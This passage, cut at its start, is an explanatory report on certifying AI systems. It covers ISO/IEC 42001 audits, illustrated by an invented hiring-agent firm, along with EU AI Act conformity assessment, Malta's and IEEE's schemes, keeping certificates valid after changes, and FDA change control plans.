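- **Raw job applications.** The retailer's contract forbids the firm to pass them on. The auditor could look at a sample on the firm's premises with names hidden, and the audit can go ahead on that condition.
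- **Results of bias tests.** The firm's lawyers want to keep them secret in case an applicant sues. Without them, nobody can tell whether the firm acts on bad results, and the certification body should refuse to start.

A certificate does not have to mention what the firm withheld. In the second case, the certificate would not tell the retailer that the auditor saw only a sample with the names hidden. The audit team has to refer to the evidence behind its findings in the audit report. The retailer could ask for that report, but the certification body needs the firm's consent to share it.

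### Stage 1: design and readiness

An initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system by reading the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. They also assess whether the firm is ready for a full audit and tell it what further records they may want to see.

At the hiring firm, the auditor might notice that the risk assessment covers the engineers' own changes at length but the supplier's changes in a single line. She reports this as an area of concern, meaning a weakness that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. The certification body reviews her written report before deciding whether to continue, and it considers how much time the firm needs to address such concerns when it sets the date for stage 2. If the problems are serious, it can postpone or cancel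 stage 2. If the firm reorganises before stage 2, the auditors may have to repeat part of stage 1.

Stage 1 catches missing and contradictory documents cheaply, but it provides little evidence about practice.

### Stage 2: whether the firm follows its own rules

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the management system works and whether the firm follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They first meet with the firm to confirm the scope, the plan and how they will grade findings. Over the following days, they interview staff, watch them work and examine records, all by sampling. If they find an immediate and serious danger, such as applicants' data open to anyone on the internet, the team leader must report it to the firm at once rather than wait for the closing meeting.

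The team can do part of the audit remotely, which suits a firm whose product and records are online. The certification body must first analyse whether remote work would make the audit less effective, and the audit report must list the parts done remotely.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditors determine whether the management system is effective, whether the firm has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and whether it has achieved its own objectives. The hiring firm's objectives might include keeping wrongful rejections below 5 per cent. The auditor would ask for the monthly figures, check how staff calculated them and see what happened in a month when the rate reached 7 per cent. She would not normally measure the rate herself, and she has no mandate to object that 5 per cent is too high if the firm can justify that limit under its own risk criteria.

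The auditor also doesn't check whether the agent is lawful. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit to determine whether the management system can ensure that the firm meets its legal obligations, but a note adds that this "is not a legal compliance audit". She might verify that a named person follows changes in employment law and passes them on to the engineers. A court would have to decide whether the agent discriminates against older applicants in the legal sense.

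### Grading the findings

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Serious doubt about whether a process is under control can justify a major grading. So can several minor nonconformities related to the same requirement, because together they may reveal a failure of the system.

The auditor must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement, set out the evidence in detail and go through it with the firm. She may not suggest the cause or the solution, because that would be advising the firm she audits. The firm responds with a correction, which repairs the fault, and a corrective action, which removes its cause. The table below shows two invented findings from the hiring firm's audit. The auditor writes the first four rows, and the firm writes the next three.

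| | Major nonconformity | Minor nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Clause 8.2: assess AI risks again when significant changes occur | Clause 7.2: keep evidence that staff are competent |
| Finding | The firm did not assess the risks when its supplier replaced the model | The firm has no evidence that one member of the support team took a required course |
| Evidence | The firm's procedure lists a new model as a significant change. Logs show new models on 16 September 2025 and 10 February 2026, and the risk register has no entry for either. The release manager confirmed that nobody made an assessment | Of twelve training files, eleven contain the certificate for the complaints course. The twelfth belongs to an employee who joined in March. In an interview she described the complaints procedure correctly |
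| Reason for the grade | Both new models of the past year bypassed the control, so the firm cannot rely on it | A single lapse, with no sign that anyone mishandled a complaint |
| Correction | The firm assesses the risks of the current model and tests the agent again | The employee takes the course and her manager files the certificate |
| Cause | Engineers request approval for their own changes, but the supplier's updates arrived automatically | The checklist for new staff does not mention the course |
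| Corrective action | The firm fixes the model version in its settings, and its release software rejects a new version that has no completed assessment | The firm adds the course to the checklist and looks through the files of everyone who joined in the past year |
| Needed before certification | The certification body verifies that the correction and corrective action are in place and effective | The certification body accepts the plan |

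Two auditors could easily disagree about such cases. If the firm had skipped the assessment for one new model out of six, some would call the nonconformity minor. The grade matters because a major nonconformity delays the certificate and the firm pays for the extra work. The rules prohibit recording a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", but they do not as clearly prohibit grading a major nonconformity as minor, so the reviewer at the certification body needs to compare the grade with the evidence.

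Some audits produce no nonconformities. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports on Dynascale, a real company similar to the hiring firm. Dynascale is based in Douglas and makes AI and workforce-management products for retail, hospitality and other industries. The British Assessment Bureau certified it to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 after a combined audit that found no nonconformities. That result may well reflect careful preparation, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how long the auditors were there and what they sampled. A company that started with serious gaps can also finish with a clean record if it deals with every concern from stage 1 in time.

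### The six-month limit and the decision

The hiring firm's stage 2 ended on 12 June 2026. The certification body has six months, until 12 December, to verify that the firm has dealt with the major nonconformity. If it misses that date, it has to repeat stage 2 before it can recommend a certificate. The limit makes sense because the rest of the evidence is getting older too. By December, the staff the auditors interviewed may have left and the agent may have been updated several times.

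The firm changed its release software in July. The supplier released another model in September, and in October the auditor saw from the logs that the software had blocked it until the risk assessment was complete. If the supplier had released nothing before December, she could have watched an engineer try to install a new version without an assessment. That test would have shown that the block works, but not that staff complete the assessment carefully under a real deadline.

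The firm needs only a plan to correct the minor nonconformity, and the auditors check the result at the first yearly surveillance audit. A firm can therefore receive its certificate while minor nonconformities are still open.

To safeguard impartiality, the people who grant or refuse the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. They receive the audit report, comments on the nonconformities, the firm's corrections, confirmation that the audit met its objectives, and the audit team's recommendation. They can send the file back with questions, and they are well placed to notice that the evidence for a finding is thin or that a grade looks generous. But they work from the file, which won't show that the firm failed to assess new models if the auditors never asked about them. If the certification body refuses the certificate, the firm can appeal to people who neither audited it nor made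 the decision.

### What the certificate states

The hiring firm's certificate might read as follows. The details are invented, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 or ISO/IEC 42006 requires each line.

> **Certificate no. AI-2026-0417**
>
> **Holder:** the firm's name and the address of its head office
>
> **Standard:** ISO/IEC 42001:2023
>
> **Scope:** development, sale and support of an AI agent for screening job applications, at the head office
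>
> **Statement of applicability:** version 3, dated 14 July 2026
>
> **Valid from** 2 November 2026 **to** 1 November 2029
>
> This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.
>
> **Issued by:** name, address and mark of the certification body, with the signature of the person authorised to sign

The certificate cannot take effect before the date of the decision, so it does not cover the months of the audit. It usually lasts three years. The version number of the statement of applicability matters because two firms with identical scopes may have chosen different controls. The retailer should ask the firm for version 3 and check which controls it leaves out. The certification body can tell the retailer whether the certificate is still valid and what its scope is, but nearly everything else about the audit is confidential.

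The auditors examined the firm's management of AI, not the agent, so the firm may not put the certification mark on the agent or its packaging. It can write on its website that a named certification body has certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001, but it cannot advertise an "ISO 42001-certified screening agent". If it does, the certification body must act, perhaps first by asking the firm to correct the wording, and in serious cases by suspending or withdrawing the certificate.

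### How many certificates exist, and what two of them cover

The yearly ISO Survey is the main count of management-system certificates, and its latest edition is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from the new global association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards in the survey on 31 December 2025. ISO 9001 (1,611,729 certificates), ISO 14001 on environmental management (739,390) and ISO 45001 on safety at work (599,532) make up about 90 per cent of the total. The announcement gives no separate number for ISO/IEC 42001. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certification bodies, and its closing date means that it leaves out all certificates from 2026, including Dynascale's.

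Companies that sell services around the standard have published their own estimates. The compliance software company ISMS.online estimated that fewer than 500 organisations were certified in early 2026, and the training company NovelVista cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 in the middle of the year. These rough figures come from interested parties. ISMS.online uses the low number as a selling point, since a certificate that few competitors hold gives its owner an advantage. Still, the order of magnitude is plausible for a standard published in December 2023. The much older ISO/IEC 27001 had 96,709 certificates in the previous edition of the survey, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

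Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and said it was the first major cloud provider to do so. The certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work; Amazon Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A customer of any other AWS service would have to check whether AWS has since added it to the certificate. If the hiring firm rented another developer's model through Bedrock, the certificate would be some evidence that AWS handles changes and incidents in an orderly way, but hardly any evidence of how that developer trained the model.

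Anthropic received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026), an online reference work that wrongly calls the certificate the first. The handbook does not give the certificate's scope, so readers cannot tell which products or activities the auditors examined. It also lists IBM Granite as a certificate holder, but Granite is a family of AI models, and only an organisation can hold this certificate.

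## Carrying out the initial audit of an AI system

The hiring firm now holds a certificate for how it manages AI, but no outsider has yet judged the agent. The retail chain cannot rely on European law to require an independent assessment. The AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, but it has the firm do the assessment. It requires independent assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, whose safety laws already require it.

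### Who assesses which system

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, meaning the company that markets a system under its own name, must show before selling it in the EU that it meets them. The law calls this a conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, gives the current rules on who carries it out:

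| System | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Cameras that identify people at a distance; emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case it may assess the system itself |
| Seven other listed areas (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Screening job applications; scoring credit; grading students | The provider alone |
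| Products under certain EU safety laws (Annex I, Section A) | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

The hiring agent belongs in the second row, since Annex III names systems "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The firm cannot choose to have a notified body assess the agent. In July 2026, the European Union added a list of codes that defines what notified bodies may assess. The list has entries for biometric systems and regulated products but none for hiring. The firm could still pay a private certification body to examine the agent, but the resulting certificate would not replace the assessment the Act requires.

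The Commission can extend the notified-body route to hiring without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The first point will be hard to judge because, without outside checks in advance, most of the evidence will come from complaints, incidents and spot checks by the authorities.

The July amendments clarify that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a product's manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the law covering the product allows self-assessment, the manufacturer may still self-assess, provided it also applies standards covering all the AI Act's requirements. Most of those standards are unfinished, so few manufacturers can do this yet. Machinery now follows separate rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

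### The firm's assessment of its own agent

Annex VI, which sets out self-assessment, is only a few lines long. The firm makes three checks:

1. Its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act.
2. The technical documentation shows that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The way the firm designed and developed the agent, and its plan for monitoring the agent after release, match that documentation.

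The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity "under the sole responsibility of the provider", adds the CE marking and enters the agent in an EU database. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is a first-party declaration, not a certificate. Buyers can tell the difference from the marking. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters CE, so the hiring agent's marking will have no number.

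The documentation is more demanding than the procedure. It must describe the design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people customers will use the system on. It must also state how accurate the system is for particular groups and include dated test reports signed by those responsible. The self-assessment is likely to miss what the specification overlooks, such as career breaks. But the signed reports will show what the firm tested, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, can ask for them later. An equality body can obtain them through that authority. A rejected applicant can find the declaration and the instructions for use in the public database, but not the test reports.

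Two of the July amendments help with problems that the firm would face in any audit. The first lets providers exceptionally process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The second requires the firm and the supplier of its bought model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs in order to comply, and either can be fined for a breach. The firm may still not get the model's weights, but it has a legal basis for demanding more than marketing material.

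With 120 people, the firm probably also counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. If so, it may use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission must provide, and possibly a simplified quality management system.

### What a notified body does

The hiring agent never goes to a notified body, so Annex VII needs a different example. Suppose another company sells cameras that pick out banned supporters as they enter a football stadium, in a country whose law permits this. The company has not applied harmonised standards for every requirement, so it needs a notified body.

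The company may choose any notified body designated for such systems, but must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. This stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer. The company does not have this choice in two cases. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. If the company also developed the general-purpose AI model behind the system, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission delegates the work to a notified body at the company's expense.

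Annex VII combines an audit of the organisation with an examination of the product. In the audit, the notified body decides whether the company's quality management system meets Article 17, which covers design, development and testing. The company submits the quality management system's documentation, a list of the AI products that system covers and a description of how the company keeps it effective. The notified body must give reasons for its decision.

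In the second part, it examines the technical documentation for the cameras. Its further powers depend on conditions:

| Step | When the notified body may take it |
|---|---|
| Examine the technical documentation | Always |
| Get full access to the training, validation and testing data | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
| Demand more evidence or further tests from the company | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
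| Run its own tests | When the company's tests do not satisfy it; it must then test |
| Examine the model, including its parameters | When this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, on a reasoned request |

A system can therefore pass without any independent test if the notified body is satisfied with the company's own results. The certificate is then based on the notified body's critical review of those results.

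An example shows how critical that reading needs to be. Suppose the company ran its cameras on 5,000 randomly chosen visitors who were not banned, and the system raised no false alarm. By the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of tests, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.06 per cent. In a crowd of 30,000, that could still mean 18 innocent supporters stopped at each match. To show that the number is below three, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a false alarm. A notified body that noticed this could demand the additional tests or run them itself.

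It would then have to decide how many false alarms are too many, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure.

Allowing access to the model only as a last resort protects trade secrets, and for many purposes it barely limits the audit, because false alarms, missed matches and differences between ethnic groups all show up in the outputs. The restriction matters more for faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger, such as a pattern on a scarf that an attacker has trained the system to ignore. Before looking inside the model, a notified body would have to explain why documents, data and output tests are not enough, but it may have no specific reason for suspicion until it has looked.

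### The certificate or the refusal

If the cameras meet the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", named after the main evidence, the technical documentation. The certificate identifies the company and the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and lists any conditions. The certificate and its annexes must contain the information others need to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control the system in use.

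If the cameras fail the audit, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with it, and the company must retrain the system before applying again. The company can appeal the refusal.

A certificate lasts at most four years for a system in Annex III, such as the cameras, and at most five for AI in the products of Annex I. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment, each time for up to the same period. Meanwhile, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the cameras again. The company must report changes that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

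The company uploads a copy of the certificate to the EU database, where the stadium's owners and visitors can read it. If the notified body refuses a certificate, it reports the refusal to its supervising authority and to other notified bodies, but the Act does not require it to tell the public. For biometric systems in policing and border control, the database entry is in a restricted section and does not include the certificate.

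### The new dates

The requirements for Annex III systems, including the hiring agent and the cameras, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as originally planned. Those for AI in Annex I products will apply from 2 August 2028. The rules on how to carry out a conformity assessment were not postponed, so a provider can in principle go through the procedure early.

Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm could therefore rush a product to market in November 2027 to avoid the assessment. This would help the hiring firm little if it changes its agent often, because switching to a new model could well count as a significant change.

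### The shortage of notified bodies

Before a company can act as a notified body, a national authority must assess and designate it, then notify the Commission and the other member states of the types of system the company may assess. Accreditation supports an application but is not the same as notification.

Press reports have blurred the difference between accreditation and authorisation to carry out assessments. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric systems under the Act, with accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described DEKRA as the first organisation officially authorised to carry out the assessments, which goes further than accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, also advertises accredited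 assessments in *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*. It is unclear whether any body had been notified under the Act by early December 2026. The codes that notifications must use became law only on 27 July.

Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, told the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act. In a later statement, written before the July amendments were final, Team-NB pointed out that almost two years had passed largely unused. It expected designation procedures to start perhaps in early 2027, leaving less than two years to designate the notified bodies and assess the devices. It predicted bottlenecks and differences between countries, and it warned that implementation would fail for medical devices if policy did not change.

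Team-NB's members sell these assessments and would benefit from simpler designation rules. But they went through a similar process under the EU's medical-device regulations, so their estimate deserves weight. The July amendments address part of the complaint. Where a product law provides for it, a notified body can apply once under both that law and the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for products may also assess AI before they have a separate designation, if the authorities have already checked certain requirements such as independence and competence. According to the amending regulation's recitals, this permission lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would end about six months before the requirements for medical devices apply, so it mainly helps manufacturers who apply early.

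Biometric systems have the tighter schedule, with less than a year left. For these systems, the late standards make the shortage worse, because a provider that cannot apply harmonised standards must use a notified body. If the remaining standards arrive in time, some providers will be able to assess their own systems. That would relieve the notified bodies but also reduce the number of independent assessments.

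### Malta: checking the code against a blueprint

Malta's government certification scheme predates the AI Act. It first covered blockchain and other "innovative technology arrangements", and added AI in October 2019. The applicant writes a blueprint describing the system's important features, and an outside auditor checks whether the software works as the blueprint describes. *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (Malta Digital Innovation Authority, 2019) sets out what the auditor has to examine and what a blueprint must contain.

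The applicant chooses an auditor from the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's register. The auditor must be independent of everyone who owns, administers or operates the system, according to *Summary of the 3 main acts related to blockchain technology*, a guide by the law firm Muscat Mizzi. The audit follows ISAE 3000 (Business Today, *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies*), an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. The authority then reviews the people involved, the documentation and the software for itself. Its page about the legislation describes its access to the software as that of an ordinary user, so the auditor examines the software in more depth.

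The certificate names the purposes and qualities for which the authority has certified the system. According to the Malta Employers' Association, it has a unique number, and the holder must post it in a place they have reported to the authority. The corporate-services firm CSB Group reports that the authority has also consulted on a compulsory "enhanced" audit of safety-critical systems by specially recognised auditors.

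MaltaCEOs.mt's *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* explains the idea with the example of a button labelled "transact". The auditor confirms that pressing it carries out the transaction described in the blueprint. This works well for software whose code fixes its behaviour, as in most blockchain applications, but less well for a trained model. If the hiring firm's blueprint specifies that a recruiter sees every application with a career gap, an auditor can find that rule in the code. If it requires the agent to recommend the best-qualified applicants, the auditor has no line of code to check, because the behaviour comes from the model's weights. The blueprint would have to state an error rate, and the auditor would have to measure it.

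Malta's certification scheme is voluntary. Kenneth Brincat, the authority's chief executive, said in Camilleri Clarke's *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that this might change as EU policy developed, but the AI Act did not make Maltese certificates compulsory. Malta amended its certification fees in 2023, so the legal framework was still in place then. It is unclear how many AI systems the authority has certified, or whether it still receives applications for them. Five auditors registered, which shows that firms were ready to supply audits but not whether AI developers wanted them.

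### IEEE CertifAIEd: a case for ethics

IEEE offers a voluntary ethics certificate called CertifAIEd. Its four groups of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor first profiles the system to identify which ethical risks matter in its setting. For the hiring agent, bias would rank high. The assessor then collects evidence on the relevant criteria and builds a "case for ethics", a structured argument that the system deserves the certificate. A separate certifier reviews the case before the system receives IEEE's mark.

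A structured argument is better than a checklist in one respect: it shows the assessor's reasoning. Suppose the assessor argues that the agent treats parents fairly because the firm removes names and family details from applications. The certifier can object that a three-year gap in a CV reveals much the same information, and ask what evidence addresses this. Benbouzid and colleagues recommended structured arguments for the same reason.

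Separating the assessor from the certifier protects against weak reasoning better than against incomplete evidence, because the certifier reviews a file. If the assessor accepted a bias test with too few applicants over 55, the certifier can notice the small number, but a test that the firm ran and never mentioned will not appear in the file. The assessor also selects the evidence and argues for a conclusion, which may make it harder to see what is missing.

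### The three designs compared

| | AI Act, Annex VII | Malta | IEEE CertifAIEd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A high-risk system and the provider's quality management system | A technology arrangement for stated purposes | An AI system in its setting |
| Criteria | Legal requirements, with few numerical limits | The authority's control objectives and the applicant's blueprint | Four groups of ethical criteria |
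| Tests | The provider's; the notified body's own if those do not satisfy it | A check that functions match the blueprint | Mainly an assessment of evidence, including tests by the client |
| Access | Documents, data where relevant, the model as a last resort | The software and its documentation | Evidence that the client supplies |
| Publicity | Certificate in an EU database, with exceptions for policing and borders | A numbered certificate in a notified place | A mark; buyers can ask to see the case |
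| Validity | At most four or five years, with periodic audits | Subject to renewal | Buyers should check the individual certificate |

The hiring firm could in principle use the Maltese or IEEE design, but not Annex VII, and its choice would depend on what worries the retailer. A Maltese auditor could confirm that doubtful rejections go to a recruiter. An IEEE assessor would be more likely to ask whether anyone had thought about parents returning to work. Annex VII is the best model for checking error rates, since the assessor can demand data and must run tests if the provider's own tests are inadequate. A private certification body could copy that procedure for the hiring agent and add a fixed sample and threshold.

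### Behaviour in use

All three designs examine the system before or at certification, and none requires the assessor to measure how the agent treats applicants in the retailer's own account. The retailer may add an instruction to prefer people with recent shop experience. The agent would then turn away more parents returning to work, even though its code still matches the blueprint, the case for ethics reads well and the test reports are genuine.

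The AI Act comes closest to covering this, because it requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use. But in the hiring case, the firm does this work itself, and no notified body audits it. Under Annex VII, a notified body periodically audits the quality management system, but further tests of the product are optional. Some private schemes, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents, require repeated tests while the certificate is in force.

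Without waiting for a certification scheme, the retailer can make the firm run the bias test on the retailer's own configuration before the agent goes live, and have an outsider draw the sample from the retailer's past applications.

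## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

The hiring firm's organisation certificate runs from 2 November 2026 to 1 November 2029. If the supplier keeps up its recent pace, it will replace the agent's model about six times in that period. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors return at intervals, but the agent may be a different product by their next visit.

### Surveillance audits and recertification

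At the start, the certification body plans the whole three-year cycle, with an initial audit, surveillance audits in the first and second years after the certification decision, and a recertification audit in the third. The text that NABCB reproduces requires at least one surveillance audit in every calendar year except the year of recertification. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision.

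These limits still allow long gaps between visits. The auditors could visit the hiring firm in January 2027 and next in October 2028, 21 months later. By then, the supplier would probably have released three or four new models. Automated monitoring could fill part of the gap, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require it. The certification body may also ask the firm questions, request documents or read its website between visits.

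A surveillance audit is partial, but the auditors must always look at internal audits and management reviews, complaints, changes, planned improvements, how the firm controls its daily operations, and whether it is achieving its objectives. They also check what the firm did about earlier nonconformities and how it refers to its certificate. At the hiring firm, they would ask for the training record that was missing at the initial audit and look for advertisements that call the agent certified.

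ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify the programme it chooses. Under this rule, the body could visit more than once a year if a firm changes its agent every week. The audit report must give the current version of the statement of applicability and any significant changes since the last audit.

If the auditors find nothing that could lead to suspension or withdrawal, the team leader's positive conclusion is enough to keep the certificate in force, without the independent decision that the first certificate required.

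The recertification audit covers the whole management system and its performance over the full cycle. If the firm or the law has changed a great deal, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1. Before the old certificate expires, the firm must correct any major nonconformity and the certification body must verify the correction. Otherwise, the certificate lapses. The certification body can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete, but after six months the firm needs at least a new stage 2 audit. A restored certificate cannot be backdated, and its expiry date follows the old cycle. If the hiring firm got its certificate back in March 2030, it would have had none over the winter, and the restored certificate would run only until November 2032.

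### Short-notice audits, suspension and withdrawal

The firm must tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include changes of ownership, key staff, sites and scope, and major changes to processes. They don't include a new AI model, so the firm has to judge whether switching models is a major change to its processes.

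The certification body can audit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. If a rejected applicant sent it evidence that the agent discards every application with a career gap, for example, a month's warning would give the firm time to change its records. The certification body must tell clients in advance under what conditions it makes such visits. It must also choose the auditors with extra care, because the client has no chance to object to them.

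The certification body must suspend the certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if the firm does not allow audits at the required frequency. A firm can also ask for a suspension. The certification is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the firm solves the problem, the certification body restores the certificate. Otherwise it withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

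A reduced scope leaves out the part of the organisation that fails. This works for a company with two separate products, but would be harder for the hiring firm. If its support team kept mishandling complaints, the certification body could hardly remove support from the certificate, because the scope has to include all significant processes.

After a withdrawal, the firm must stop advertising the certificate. The retailer may still have a copy on file that looks valid until 2029, so it should check the certificate's status with the certification body before renewing its contract. It should also require the firm to report any suspension.

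### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The version of the Act marked up by Osborne Clarke defines this as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose.

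It is unclear when a change "affects" compliance. For example, a new model that wrongly rejects fewer applicants changes the agent's accuracy, which is one of the requirements, but the agent may comply just as well as before. According to the think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026), the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this question in June 2026.

The intended purpose depends on what the provider wrote in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the hiring firm described the purpose as "supporting recruitment", it could add video interview scoring and argue that the purpose had not changed. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that providers are responsible for describing the purpose clearly and unambiguously. Wording this broad would hardly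 meet that standard.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The description must include the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

The hiring agent does not learn from the applications it screens, so this exception does not apply to it. But the general definition excludes changes that the provider planned, for any kind of system. The firm could therefore describe a switch to the supplier's next model in its initial assessment and avoid a second assessment. Since the firm assesses itself, no outsider would review the plan beforehand. If the firm wrote only that it "may replace the model", the plan would be too vague to assess, and a market surveillance authority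 would have good grounds to reject the claim that the switch was planned.

A provider with a certificate from a notified body, such as the company that sells stadium cameras, must tell the notified body before it makes a change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The company must also tell the notified body about any changes it intends to make to its quality management system. If the cameras no longer meet the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the notified body sets.

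A customer can also make a substantial modification. If the retailer makes one to the hiring agent, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's authorisation for each change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The authorisation is a licence rather than a certificate, but a certification scheme could copy the procedure.

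The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts of a plan as the FDA's December 2024 edition: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment.

In one of the agency's examples, reported by Healthcare Dive, software in an intensive care unit combines heart, blood-pressure and oxygen readings and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

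**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change with its reason and expected effect on performance. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner, but the device must keep its intended use.

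**Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out four things in advance:

| Component | What the manufacturer specifies | Possible entry for the alarm software |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect new data, represent patient groups and keep test data away from developers | Test recordings come from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining | Retraining starts after 10,000 new patient records |
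| Performance evaluation | Tests, statistics and the results needed to pass | Fewer false alarms, and no more missed emergencies than before |
| Update procedures | How it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards | Nurses receive new instructions, and the manufacturer tracks missed emergencies |

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with each change against the unchanged device, and weighs the benefits and risks, including bias. It also explains how the tests control those risks, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

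The manufacturer has to test each new version against both the last version and the original. Suppose the alarm software misses 4 per cent of emergencies, and each update is allowed to miss up to one percentage point more than the version it replaces. After five updates, the software could miss 9 per cent even though every update passed. If the same margin were also applied to the original, no update that passed could miss more than 5 per cent.

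Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the manufacturer tests ten on independent samples, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The protocol must therefore commit the manufacturer to recording any failure it cannot resolve and not making that change. The manufacturer can still try again, but an inspector can count the attempts.

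The FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under an authorised plan, so it relies on the manufacturer to follow the protocol. For devices that need full premarket approval, the agency must reject the plan if the manufacturer's quality system does not meet the rules. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the agency can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

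GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, software for planning cancer treatment, is a recent example. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared the software and describes it as able to evolve without a new review each time. "Self-updating" may be too strong, because a plan for changes can also cover updates that engineers prepare and install by hand. A hospital should read the public summary of the clearance, where the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the planned changes and the tests for them.

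Other countries may follow. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for such plans in August 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The method is less settled for generative AI, which the hiring agent depends on. That month, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after release.

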